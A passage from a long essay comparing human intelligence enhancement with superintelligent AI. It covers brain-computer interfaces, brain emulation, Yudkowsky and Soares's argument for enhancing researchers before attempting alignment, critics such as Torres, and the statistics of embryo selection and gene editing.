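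It then runs into Bostrom's point about installing an artificial mind in a skull. Suppose the artificial part of a merged thinker produced a million bits of results per second and the biological part could attend to 10. The person would be aware of one part in 100,000. If she insisted on approving every step, the whole system would slow to her pace and lose to machines with no human attached. If she let it run, it might make discoveries, but they would be hers in much the same way that a separate computer's discoveries would be its owner's. Kurzweil would reply that she *is* the whole system, and that people are unaware of most of what their brains do even now. He may be right, but it is strange to call a mind that is almost entirely artificial an example of human enhancement.

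### Brain-computer interfaces in late 2026

Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. A robot sews thin threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. When the user tries or imagines a movement, software turns the brain signals into commands. The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and used to operate a tablet with a stick held in his mouth. With the implant he can play chess and video games. In July 2026 the company showed a participant steering a powered wheelchair, as the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 describes in *420亿估值背后* (2026).

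The fastest rate that Neuralink has announced for controlling a cursor is 11.32 bits per second, up from 10.39, according to *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026). In these tests the user selects targets on a screen, and each correct choice counts for more when there are more targets. On a grid of 1,024 squares, for example, a correct choice is worth about 10 bits, so the record would amount to slightly more than one square a second. Neuralink puts the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. The best user is therefore faster than most people with a mouse and close to Zheng and Meister's figure for thought, as they would have predicted, though one record doesn't rule out much faster rates.

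Writing is slower. Neuralink's participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, or 3.3 bits per second if a character carries one bit. Academic groups have done better by decoding attempted speech, and Zheng and Meister cite one system that reached 62 words a minute. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, who works full time and used a speech implant every day for two years without researchers present. The implant was 99 per cent accurate. Many academic teams use electrodes made by Blackrock Neurotech. Neuralink was still far behind Blackrock in the number of people implanted when Neurotech Reports compared the companies in *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025).

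Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its electrodes through a blood vessel next to the brain. Ten people received the device in early trials in Australia and the United States, and used it to operate phones and computers. The gentler operation seems to mean a slower device. Paradromics, a competitor, reports more than 200 bits per second for its own device and describes it as 100 to 200 times faster than Synchron's, which would put Synchron's at 1 or 2 bits per second. Paradromics' figure comes from a benchmark of how much information its device could collect from a brain, so it does not show that anyone has communicated at that speed.

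Merge Labs, a start-up OpenAI invested in, has raised $252 million but has no users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* describes it as still in early research. The company hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, and expects this to take decades, according to Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs*. If it succeeded, it would answer Bostrom's worry about surgery, but devices that stay outside the head still need much improvement. In a 2026 test, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people managed between 0.3 and 0.5 bits per second with the Brainfingers headband, compared with about 5 or 6 with a mouse.

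No company or academic group has yet shown that an implant improves a healthy person's thinking, and few have tried. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or loss of vision, and the company's implant reads signals from the brain without sending any back. The closest result came in 2018, when Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that stimulating the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, with patterns recorded from the same patient improved recall by about 35 per cent. The patients had epilepsy and already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, so the experiment does not show what stimulation would do for someone with a healthy memory.

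Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes a Neuralink speech patient who can now start an AI agent by thinking "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, which the agent carries out on his computer. A few bits of information from a human brain can start a great deal of artificial thinking. This is a remarkable gain for a man who has lost his voice, but an able-bodied person can get the same help from the agent by typing a sentence.

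### Copying the whole brain

Whole brain emulation would take the merger to its limit by turning the entire person into software. Technicians would cut a brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, use software to follow each neuron from one slice to the next, and run the resulting map on a computer. The emulation would also need a robotic or simulated body through which to sense and act.

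An emulation would avoid two of the difficulties with interfaces. Nobody would need to know the format in which a brain stores its concepts, because a sufficiently exact copy would preserve them whether or not anyone could read them. The bottleneck in human thinking would also matter less. An emulation that ran 1,000 times faster than its original would still make its choices one after another, but at 10,000 bits per second. That would be weak superintelligence, but to get new kinds of thought, someone would have to alter the copy, and would need to understand what they were altering.

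The slicing destroys the original brain, and philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive as the copy or die and leave behind a close imitation. The answer matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to understand the results personally, but it may not matter much for the growth of knowledge, since a copy of a great physicist could do physics either way.

Researchers have made progress in mapping brains but are still far from mapping a human one. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. As of late 2025, this was still the largest brain that researchers had mapped in full. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's map into a simple computer model and correctly predicted which neurons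 make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed, so a wiring diagram alone can reveal something about behaviour.

Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet produced an emulation that behaves like the living animal in all respects. The map omits much of what an emulation requires, such as the strength of each connection and the effects of chemicals that spread between neurons. Bostrom also thought that partial success might lead to an artificial mind instead of an emulated person, because engineers who had learned how parts of the brain work could use that knowledge to build one before anyone copied a human mind.

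## The case for enhancing people before building superintelligence

People who want superintelligent AI might still prefer to enhance humans first if they doubt that present humans could build it safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky came to this view after writing the manifesto of singularitarianism in 2000, when he hoped for superintelligent AI as soon as possible. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares called for a halt to the race to build superintelligent AI, and in the book's online supplement they urged scientists to work on making people more intelligent.

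### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky began with human enhancement. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, a 2008 autobiographical essay, he recalls thinking in 1995 that intelligence was the most unfair advantage in life, and that he might spend his life giving everyone more of it. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion and decided to create one. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought the answer was obvious. He had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, so he assumed that a far greater intelligence would have far better ethics.

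*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* recounts Yudkowsky's reasoning in 1997. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to explain consciousness, why anything exists, or what people ought to do. He thought the answers were too simple to be hard to find in the ordinary way, so they must lie outside the concepts humans can form, and people needed a superintelligence to find them. This combines McGinn's argument for cognitive closure with Torres's conclusion. Yudkowsky now rejects it because he thinks confusion is a fact about the confused person's mind, not about the thing that confuses them.

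He also believed he could prove that building a superintelligence was right whether or not life has a meaning. If life has no meaning, no outcome is better than any other, so building one does no harm. If life has a meaning, the superintelligence will discover it. By this argument, anyone who feared that it would wipe out humanity must think either that doing so would be right or that nothing is right. The proof depends on his unstated assumption that a mind that discovered what is right would have to do it, but a machine could know exactly what people mean by "right" and pursue something else.

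Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that until 2000 he wanted "any superintelligence, as fast as possible". Within about eight months of co-founding the Singularity Institute, he began to worry that high intelligence might not bring benevolence. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked whether a mind greater than ours would be good for the world, and described how engineers might design one that was, which he called "Friendly". At first he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless, and he still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

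Yudkowsky gave that up in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realizing that his 1997 proposals, so far as they made sense, would have led to disaster. He had known that a new technology could kill everyone, but had never really believed that the Singularity could go wrong. He decided that he didn't yet know how to build an AI and had to say so.

In December 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would like research organisations to pursue human enhancement, according to a reader's comment quoting him under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He offered to share all his ideas if someone would provide at least $100 million a year and find a way past the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration. He did not expect this to happen, and computers were getting faster in the meantime.

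In his 2006 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky still expected AI to come before human enhancement. He compared enhancing a brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747 or attaching jet engines to it, and thought it would be easier to build the plane from scratch. He feared that work on brains would be too slow, that regulators would not approve experiments on people, and that even an enhanced genius would need years to learn a field. He also believed that ordinary humans could build a Friendly AI if they first came to understand intelligence thoroughly.

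He was right that AI would come first, but companies built it without the understanding he had asked for, and he no longer thinks ordinary humans are likely to make it safe. He turned back to enhancement because he had lost hope in the alternative, not because he had new evidence that enhancement was easy.

### Why present humans might not be good enough

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that alignment looks solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers. They worry most that people cannot tell whether they have solved it. Alchemists sincerely believed that they were learning to turn lead into gold, which physicists can now do by knocking particles out of lead atoms. Knowing how to do it ought to feel different from merely thinking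 that one knows, but the alchemists could not feel the difference. In most sciences such a mistake does little lasting harm because experiments eventually expose it, but a mistake about a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to correct it.

Small differences in judgement could matter when a design depends on many decisions. Suppose there are 20 separate decisions and getting any of them wrong would be fatal. Researchers who are right 90 per cent of the time would get all 20 right only about 12 per cent of the time. Researchers who are right 99 per cent of the time would do so about 82 per cent of the time. Nobody knows how many such decisions alignment involves, or whether mistakes in them would be independent, as this calculation assumes.

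Many AI researchers hope that AI systems will work out how to keep a superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve such a difficult problem would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its solution. AI systems have since solved problems that had defeated the best mathematicians, and no disaster followed, so great ability in one field does not automatically make a machine a threat. The second objection is stronger, because a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but no similar check can show whether a proposal would keep a superintelligence safe.

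Yudkowsky and Soares would rather give the alignment problem to more intelligent humans. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares take Einstein as evidence that thinking can sometimes replace trial and error, since he found general relativity from slight hints, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. But in 1913 he published a version with the wrong equations, which he corrected in 1915. This supports their view that even Einstein would not be good enough to align a superintelligence at the first attempt, but it also makes it harder to be confident that someone slightly better would be.

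Greater intelligence might not make people better at doubting themselves. By his own account, Yudkowsky was very good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but did not examine his own as closely, and he spent six years defending a plan that could have killed everyone. An enhanced researcher with the same habit would find better arguments for a bad design. Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on enhancement improving self-criticism along with other abilities, but they offer no evidence that it would.

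Their plan also assumes that alignment is, in McGinn's terms, a problem rather than a mystery. They think it is hard for people like us but solvable by people who think as we do, only better. If alignment required concepts that no human brain could form, making people somewhat smarter than Einstein would not be enough. If David Deutsch is right that humans can understand anything, unenhanced researchers could solve it too, although they might need much longer.

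### Why AI would have to wait

Yudkowsky and Soares say that human enhancement cannot win a race against AI. They imagine many enhanced researchers spending years or decades on alignment. They write that six years would not be enough, and that the plan offers no protection if the next basic breakthrough in AI comes in 2028 or 2032. They therefore want governments to shut down frontier AI development first, and they name Meta's AI operation, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that would have to close. People who dislike the idea of enhancement can still support a shutdown, because the argument about enhancement can wait until the immediate danger is over.

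Vinge thought that no such halt could last. He argued that even if every government feared superintelligence, each advance in automation would bring such large military and economic advantages that a ban would merely ensure that someone else got it first. Yudkowsky used to hold a similar view, writing in 2006 that giving up a dangerous technology usually requires everyone to agree, which he considered impossible. A halt may be easier to enforce than it seemed in 2006, because the most advanced systems depend on huge data centres that are hard to hide. But the leading companies have not stopped, and if they never do, the enhanced researchers will probably arrive too late to help.

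Nick Bostrom proposed the same order without asking for a halt. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, under the heading "Competent humans first, please", he wrote that the most attractive path to machine superintelligence might be to enhance human beings first. He had in mind genetic engineering and better institutions for thinking and deciding collectively. He expected machines to overtake humans sooner as a result, because enhanced people would be better at computer science. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, likewise warns that biological enhancement might hasten an intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought enhancement would still be worth it if more competent people were in charge of the transition.

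Enhancing people first works only if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up AI development. Suppose that unenhanced humans would build a superintelligence in 30 years, and that enhanced humans would do all research twice as fast. Enhanced humans would build it in 15 years, having done the same amount of safety research as unenhanced humans would have done in 30.

### Whether intelligence favours safety

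In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, gives a reason to expect extra intelligence to help safety researchers more than people building powerful AI. He points out that the builders can fail many times and learn from each failure, while safety researchers may get only one attempt at making the first superintelligence safe, so they have to rely much more on theory. Recent history partly fits this argument, since AI companies owe much of their progress to larger computers and repeated experiments. But the companies also needed good ideas, and enhanced researchers would supply more of those too.

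Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would also weaken the motive for building superintelligence, because people would have less reason to gamble on it if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page inviting biologists and investors to contact them. They add that more intelligent people might be better at designing treaties, laws and professional rules, which would reduce the danger even if nobody solved alignment. These benefits would also take decades to arrive, so a halt would still be needed.

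Benson-Tilsen expects that smarter AI researchers would see the danger more vividly, just as someone who understands exponential growth becomes alarmed early in an epidemic. Today's researchers would also find it harder to carry on if many people who were clearly smarter and better informed told them the work was too dangerous. He admits that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder when a danger feels concrete and close.

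Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument uses Bostrom's "reversal test". Anyone who doubts that raising intelligence would make humanity safer should ask whether lowering it would. If not, the doubter has to believe that present human intelligence happens to be at the safest possible level, which would be a strange coincidence. He does not claim that this is a real proof, and its first step, that lowering intelligence would not make humanity safer, is doubtful. A less intelligent humanity might never have invented computers, and so would have been in no danger from AI. It might have been in more danger from famine and disease, but the argument is about the risk from AI.

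Some critics object that many enhanced people would go to work for AI companies. Benson-Tilsen replies that a society that steers its cleverest people into dangerous work has something badly wrong with it, and that fixing this may take more intelligence. He doubts the sincerity of critics who raise the objection but don't try to fix the problem. This is unfair, because someone can reasonably want a problem fixed before anyone makes it worse. He also says that he favours enhancement partly because Yudkowsky does, so his support is not wholly independent of Yudkowsky's.

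### Are enhanced humans "pre-aligned"?

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced humans to AI because they think humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced researcher would have much the same brain and emotions as the rest of us, and other people could usually follow her reasoning. In their appeal to biologists, they add that some very intelligent people are very altruistic, and that people have some chance of telling who is actually kind.

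In 2006 Yudkowsky was more worried about enhanced humans. He wrote that the brain did not evolve to be modified, and that a change in the balance of its chemical messengers can be enough to trigger schizophrenia. He thought the risk of insanity would grow the further someone went beyond the natural human range. He also thought a person substantially more intelligent than anyone before them would be a risk to the whole world, because they might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

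The 2025 proposal avoids much of this danger because Yudkowsky and Soares want to raise intelligence slowly and only to the level that alignment requires. Nobody would have to stay sane while becoming a vast superintelligence. A critic could object that Yudkowsky and Soares distrust AI because nobody understands how it works, but nobody fully understands the brain either. They answer that modest enhancement would preserve whatever makes a kind person kind, whereas a machine trained on human writing may produce kind sentences for entirely different reasons. This is a good answer for people somewhat more intelligent than Einstein, but it gets weaker the further enhancement goes, so it supports enhancing researchers much better than it supports making humans superintelligent.

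In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways in which greater intelligence might lead to better behaviour. A mind might find that good behaviour served its own purposes, it might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that a highly intelligent AI could not be relied on to behave well for any of these reasons unless its makers had deliberately designed it to. Many humans, by contrast, already have a benevolent disposition and value human welfare to some degree. Self-interest is a less dependable reason for an enhanced person to behave well, because someone far abler than everyone else might no longer need their goodwill.

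### An enhanced elite

Vinge, who feared a "sinister elite" of enhanced humans, thought a machine might be kinder because it would lack our evolved rivalry. But a machine without rivalry would not necessarily care about anyone, and machines that learn from human writing may pick up some of our rivalry. Engineers would also need to choose a machine's character and check that they had succeeded, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody yet knows how to do either.

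The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more hopeful about machines. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he agrees that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction, but he thinks people might design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral. He also suggests that such minds could be worthy descendants who preserve much of what is valuable in humanity. A humble superintelligence would be safer than an arrogant one, but giving a machine lasting humility is itself an alignment problem. His proposal therefore does not help anyone who thinks alignment is beyond present humans.

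Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is "entirely reasonable" to worry that enhanced people would seize power. They would start with visibly altruistic people and have them work in an institution with well-designed incentives. Starting with altruistic people would be harder if the enhancement were genetic, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will be kind. The institution would have to choose among enhanced adults, and those it turned away would be just as intelligent as those it accepted.

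Benson-Tilsen recommends wide access instead. If only a few people can use a powerful technology, a ruthless minority may capture it, or the few may become ruthless. If nearly everyone can use it, the law-abiding majority can restrain the rest. Wide access protects better against an elite, but it would enhance many people without selecting them for kindness, and some of them would want to build AI. Even so, a few ruthless people somewhat cleverer than Einstein would be less dangerous than a hostile superintelligence, because they would still need allies, food and sleep and could not copy themselves.

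### The charge of eugenics

Émile Torres, once a supporter of enhancement, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding what they want. In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres argues that the two want only to delay superintelligence, not prevent it. Torres quotes a 2024 report in which their institute said that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". According to Torres, the two also count posthuman descendants as part of humanity, so they would not call it human extinction if our species died out but left such descendants. Torres calls the hope of replacing humans with superior posthumans "digital eugenics".

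The best evidence for this charge comes from Yudkowsky's own remarks. He has said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun, although he added that nobody faces this choice. He would let living people refuse upgrades to their brains, but he has questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones. Bostrom answered the charge of eugenics by saying that individuals should decide for themselves. But if most people came to share Yudkowsky's doubt, parents who wanted an ordinary child would face heavy pressure not to have one, even if no law forbade it.

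The charge has less bearing on whether enhanced researchers would make the world safer. A group of unusually clever volunteers would not replace the human species, and someone could support their work without wanting posthumans to follow. But whoever selected the group would decide what sort of future it worked towards, and Torres gives the public a reason to want a say in that decision.

Torres also argues that nobody, however intelligent, could control a superintelligence, and wants a permanent ban. They quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares guaranteed safety in a machine that keeps rewriting itself to perpetual motion. Well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a comparable law that rules out safe machines. Turing's halting theorem is not such a law, because it concerns checking all possible programs, and engineers would need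 to verify only the one they intended to build.

Torres's criticism of Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster is stronger. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted that the Singularity would come in 2021, and he later expected his institute to build a superintelligence by about 2010. These failures are a reason to distrust his dates, but they give little reason to think that alignment is easier than he says, because he had underestimated how hard it would be to build an AI at all.

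### Letting an aligned AI do the enhancing

Some people would instead have today's researchers build an aligned AI first, then use it to develop human enhancement much faster and more safely than biologists could alone. Yudkowsky took this possibility seriously in 2006. Engineers could in principle design a machine to improve itself stably, with wide safety margins, while natural selection gave the brain no such margins.

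The plan assumes that today's researchers can align a superintelligence, the task for which Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people. Anyone who accepts this has no need to wait for better researchers, but it would be foolish to doubt it and still let today's researchers try, counting on the result to improve human beings afterwards.

A less powerful AI might help without this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems carefully targeted at biotechnology could speed up work on enhancement. A system could be very good at genetics and neuroscience without being better than humans at everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are not experts in the biology and that it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, but biologists they have spoken to think some approaches are promising in the near term.

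## How far human enhancement could raise intelligence

No implant has yet made a healthy person think better, so transhumanists who want to raise intelligence now look mainly to genes. Companies already sell one genetic method, embryo selection, to parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Its effect on intelligence is small and fairly easy to calculate, and estimates for more ambitious genetic methods build on the same calculation.

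### Choosing one embryo from several

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, and a typical cycle produces about five viable embryos. For embryo selection, a technician takes a few cells from each embryo and a laboratory reads their DNA. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, based partly on each child's predicted traits.

No single gene has much effect on intelligence, so predicting it requires adding up many small effects. Geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on mental tests to estimate how strongly each common genetic variant is associated with higher results. A polygenic score is a count of the variants a person carries, each weighted by the strength of that association (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*).

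IQ tests put the average person at 100. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely people vary, is 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Parents who implant the embryo with the highest score, instead of an average one of their own, can expect this gain:

expected gain = (expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution) × (standard deviation of predicted IQ among sibling embryos)

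The first factor depends only on n, the number of embryos. It is the average value of the largest of n numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For ten embryos, it is 1.54. The second factor is larger when the score predicts bigger differences between siblings. If the score predicted the same IQ for every embryo, using it to choose one would not raise the child's expected IQ.

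Three very different estimates for ten embryos follow from this formula. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumed a deviation of 7.5 points, which gives a gain of about 11.5. Karavani and colleagues used a real score with a deviation of about 2.2, for which the formula gives 3.4 points, and the families in their simulation gained about 3. In September 2026 the New York company Nucleus Genomics announced a model with an expected gap of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The highest is half that gap, about 7 points, above the average, which implies a deviation of about 4.6.

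The standard deviations of the predictions differ because the scores explain different shares of the variation in IQ. Roughly half of this variation, measured as the square of the standard deviation, occurs among children of the same parents, so siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 10.6. The standard deviation of the predictions is 10.6 times the square root of the share of variation that the score explains. Karavani and colleagues' score explained 4.3 per cent, which gives 2.2. Nucleus reports about 19 per cent, which gives 4.6. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 corresponds to a score that explains half. No such score existed in 2014 or exists now. Shulman and Bostrom were calculating what parents might gain once geneticists could read nearly all the relevant variants.

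| Embryos | First factor | Gain with deviation 2.2 | Gain with deviation 4.6 | Gain with deviation 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 | 14.9 | 24.3 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. An eleventh embryo has a 1 in 11 chance of beating the first ten, while a 101st has only a 1 in 101 chance of beating the first hundred, and would probably win by less. A thousand embryos give only about twice the gain of ten, or 1.7 times by Karavani and colleagues' simpler approximation. Even *How to Make Superbabies*, an enthusiastic essay on genetic enhancement, concludes from similar figures that parents will need a better technique than choosing from more embryos. A more accurate score helps more, since one that explained four times as much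 variation would double the gain.

Real parents would gain less than the table suggests, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen (2016) modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients. Selecting from ten embryos with the best score of the time would in theory add about 3 points, but the two groups could expect only 0.39 and 0.68 of a point. With Nucleus's deviation, the same patients would still gain less than 2 points.

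An average gain is also a poor guide to any one child's IQ. Karavani and colleagues imagined average parents with ten embryos and a score that explained 15 per cent of the variation in IQ. The chosen child's expected IQ would be about 106, but the actual figure would likely fall anywhere from 88 to 125. The child would have about a one in four chance of an IQ below the population average.

### The dispute over Nucleus

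Nucleus advertised its service in the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby". One customer, who said her main aim was a healthy child, told CBS News she had spent about $10,000 on screening (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*).

The company claims to explain 19 per cent of the variation among siblings, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026). That is an ambitious claim. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* puts the best scores for cognitive and educational outcomes at up to 18 per cent, and most studies of such scores compare unrelated people, which is an easier test. Parents who did well at school may pass on both helpful genes and a house full of books, so a score can partly predict which kind of home someone grew up in. Siblings usually share a home, so comparing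 them removes much of this effect. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* notes that scores for cognitive traits often do substantially worse within families.

Part of the explanation is a statistical adjustment. According to an article that Freedom Bunker reposted, Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and then raised the result to allow for the unreliability of the study's reasoning test. This is reasonable, because parents care about a child's ability, not a single test score, but it makes the 19 per cent figure depend on an estimate of the test's reliability. The siblings also all had European ancestry. As Turley (2021) points out, many potential customers do not, and they should expect a smaller gain.

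The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus change or withdraw its claims that it can accurately tell which embryo would be taller or more intelligent. According to MeteoWeb's summary, the watchdog reasoned that an average benefit in very large groups does not show that a test can reliably rank one couple's four or five embryos. Nucleus said it would appeal because the watchdog's "conclusions cannot be reconciled". The decision came a week before the company launched its newest model, so it probably does not apply to the latest figures.

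Selecting by a score can produce a real average gain even if the score often ranks siblings wrongly. A score that explains 19 per cent of the variation among siblings would pick the more intelligent of two about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Karavani and colleagues found the same thing with height in 28 families that had nearly ten grown children on average. Their score explained about 24 per cent of the variation, but in most families the child with the highest score was not the tallest. The watchdog was therefore right about the advertisements, but its decision does not refute the figure of 7 points.

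The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) has objected more broadly. In December 2025 it concluded that polygenic screening of embryos was not ready for clinical practice and that clinics should not offer it, citing uncertain predictions and substantial ethical concerns. That conclusion is about screening for disease. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) says that doctors should not use the test to select non-medical traits but does not discuss those traits further, so the society has not assessed how well anyone can predict IQ.

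Some of the risks would be hard to discover in advance. NDTV's *Want A Tall, Smart Child?* warns that selecting for educational achievement might also select for bipolar disorder, because one gene can affect several traits. It adds that the scores used for selection are based on people now in their fifties and sixties, who grew up in a very different environment. Companies can also select against known disease risks, but this leaves less room to select for intelligence.

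### Repeating the selection

Parents choosing among their own embryos can only use the variants they already carry. Animal breeders get much further by selecting again in each generation, but a human generation takes decades. In 2009 Carl Shulman described a way to shorten it, now known as iterated embryo selection. Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes the steps from his later paper with Bostrom:

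1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which would take six months or less.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large.

Ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would take about five years, and nobody would be born until the end. If each round added 11.5 IQ points, the total would be 115. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the gain at less than 130 points, which is the source of the claim that the method could add up to 130. A gain of 130 would give an average person's descendants an IQ of about 230.

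The "less than" matters because selection uses up the variation it depends on. Once every embryo carries a helpful variant, selecting for it brings no further gain. If the first round added 11.5 points and each later round added 10 per cent less than the one before, ten rounds would add about 75 points.

The figure also assumes a much more accurate score than anyone has. In Benson-Tilsen (2024), *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the calculation starts from a real score that explained 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. Such a score correlates with IQ at about one third, so an embryo 10 standard deviations above average on the score would be about 3.3 above average in IQ, a gain of 50 points. Accuracy might also fall from round to round, because many of the variants in a score merely lie near the variants that raise intelligence on a chromosome, and each new generation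 shuffles the chromosomes and separates some of them.

Farm animals are the best evidence that selection can push a trait far beyond its original range. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. After 56 days the older strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. But fast-growing chickens are prone to leg and heart problems, and breeders could discard any line that turned out badly, which nobody could do with children.

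The main obstacle is the second step. In 2016 a team that included the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned skin cells from mice into eggs and bred live pups from them. Nobody has made a healthy human baby this way. In 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs, induced them to discard half their chromosomes, and fertilised them. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for around six days, and these embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is recreating the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. Normal eggs and sperm carry the marks an embryo needs to develop, but biologists do not fully understand how to reproduce them.

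*Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, reports that the median forecaster on the website Metaculus expected the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells by 2033. One such birth would be a long way from ten reliable rounds, but the technique would let parents choose from hundreds of embryos instead of five. By the formula, choosing the best of 500 with Nucleus's score would gain about 14 points, more than existing IVF could provide.

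Iterated selection would also weaken the tie between parents and child, because the final embryo would be a distant descendant of the original donors. Shulman and Bostrom write that to avoid inbreeding, laboratories would need many donors or would have to use some of the selection to remove harmful variants. Branwen guesses that the first such embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million, so a laboratory could not easily make a separate line for each couple, and parents would in effect be adopting an embryo that someone else had designed.

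### Editing genes

Scientists could try to create a good combination of variants instead of waiting for one to turn up. A gene editor such as CRISPR can change DNA at a chosen place, so its results do not depend on how many embryos a couple has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

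He targeted one gene, but intelligence involves thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each successful edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 10 points would take 50 edits. Editors would also have to know which variants cause higher intelligence. A genetic score can be useful for selection even if it relies on harmless variants that sit near the causal ones, but editing those harmless variants would have no effect.

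Editing can also damage the embryo. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University tried to correct a gene that causes blindness. About half the breaks they made in the DNA went unrepaired, and cells often lost part or all of the chromosome. Newer editors can change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, but making dozens of changes at once remains difficult. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that this "may be quite a few years away". He has a commercial reason to favour selection, but the technical difficulties support his estimate.

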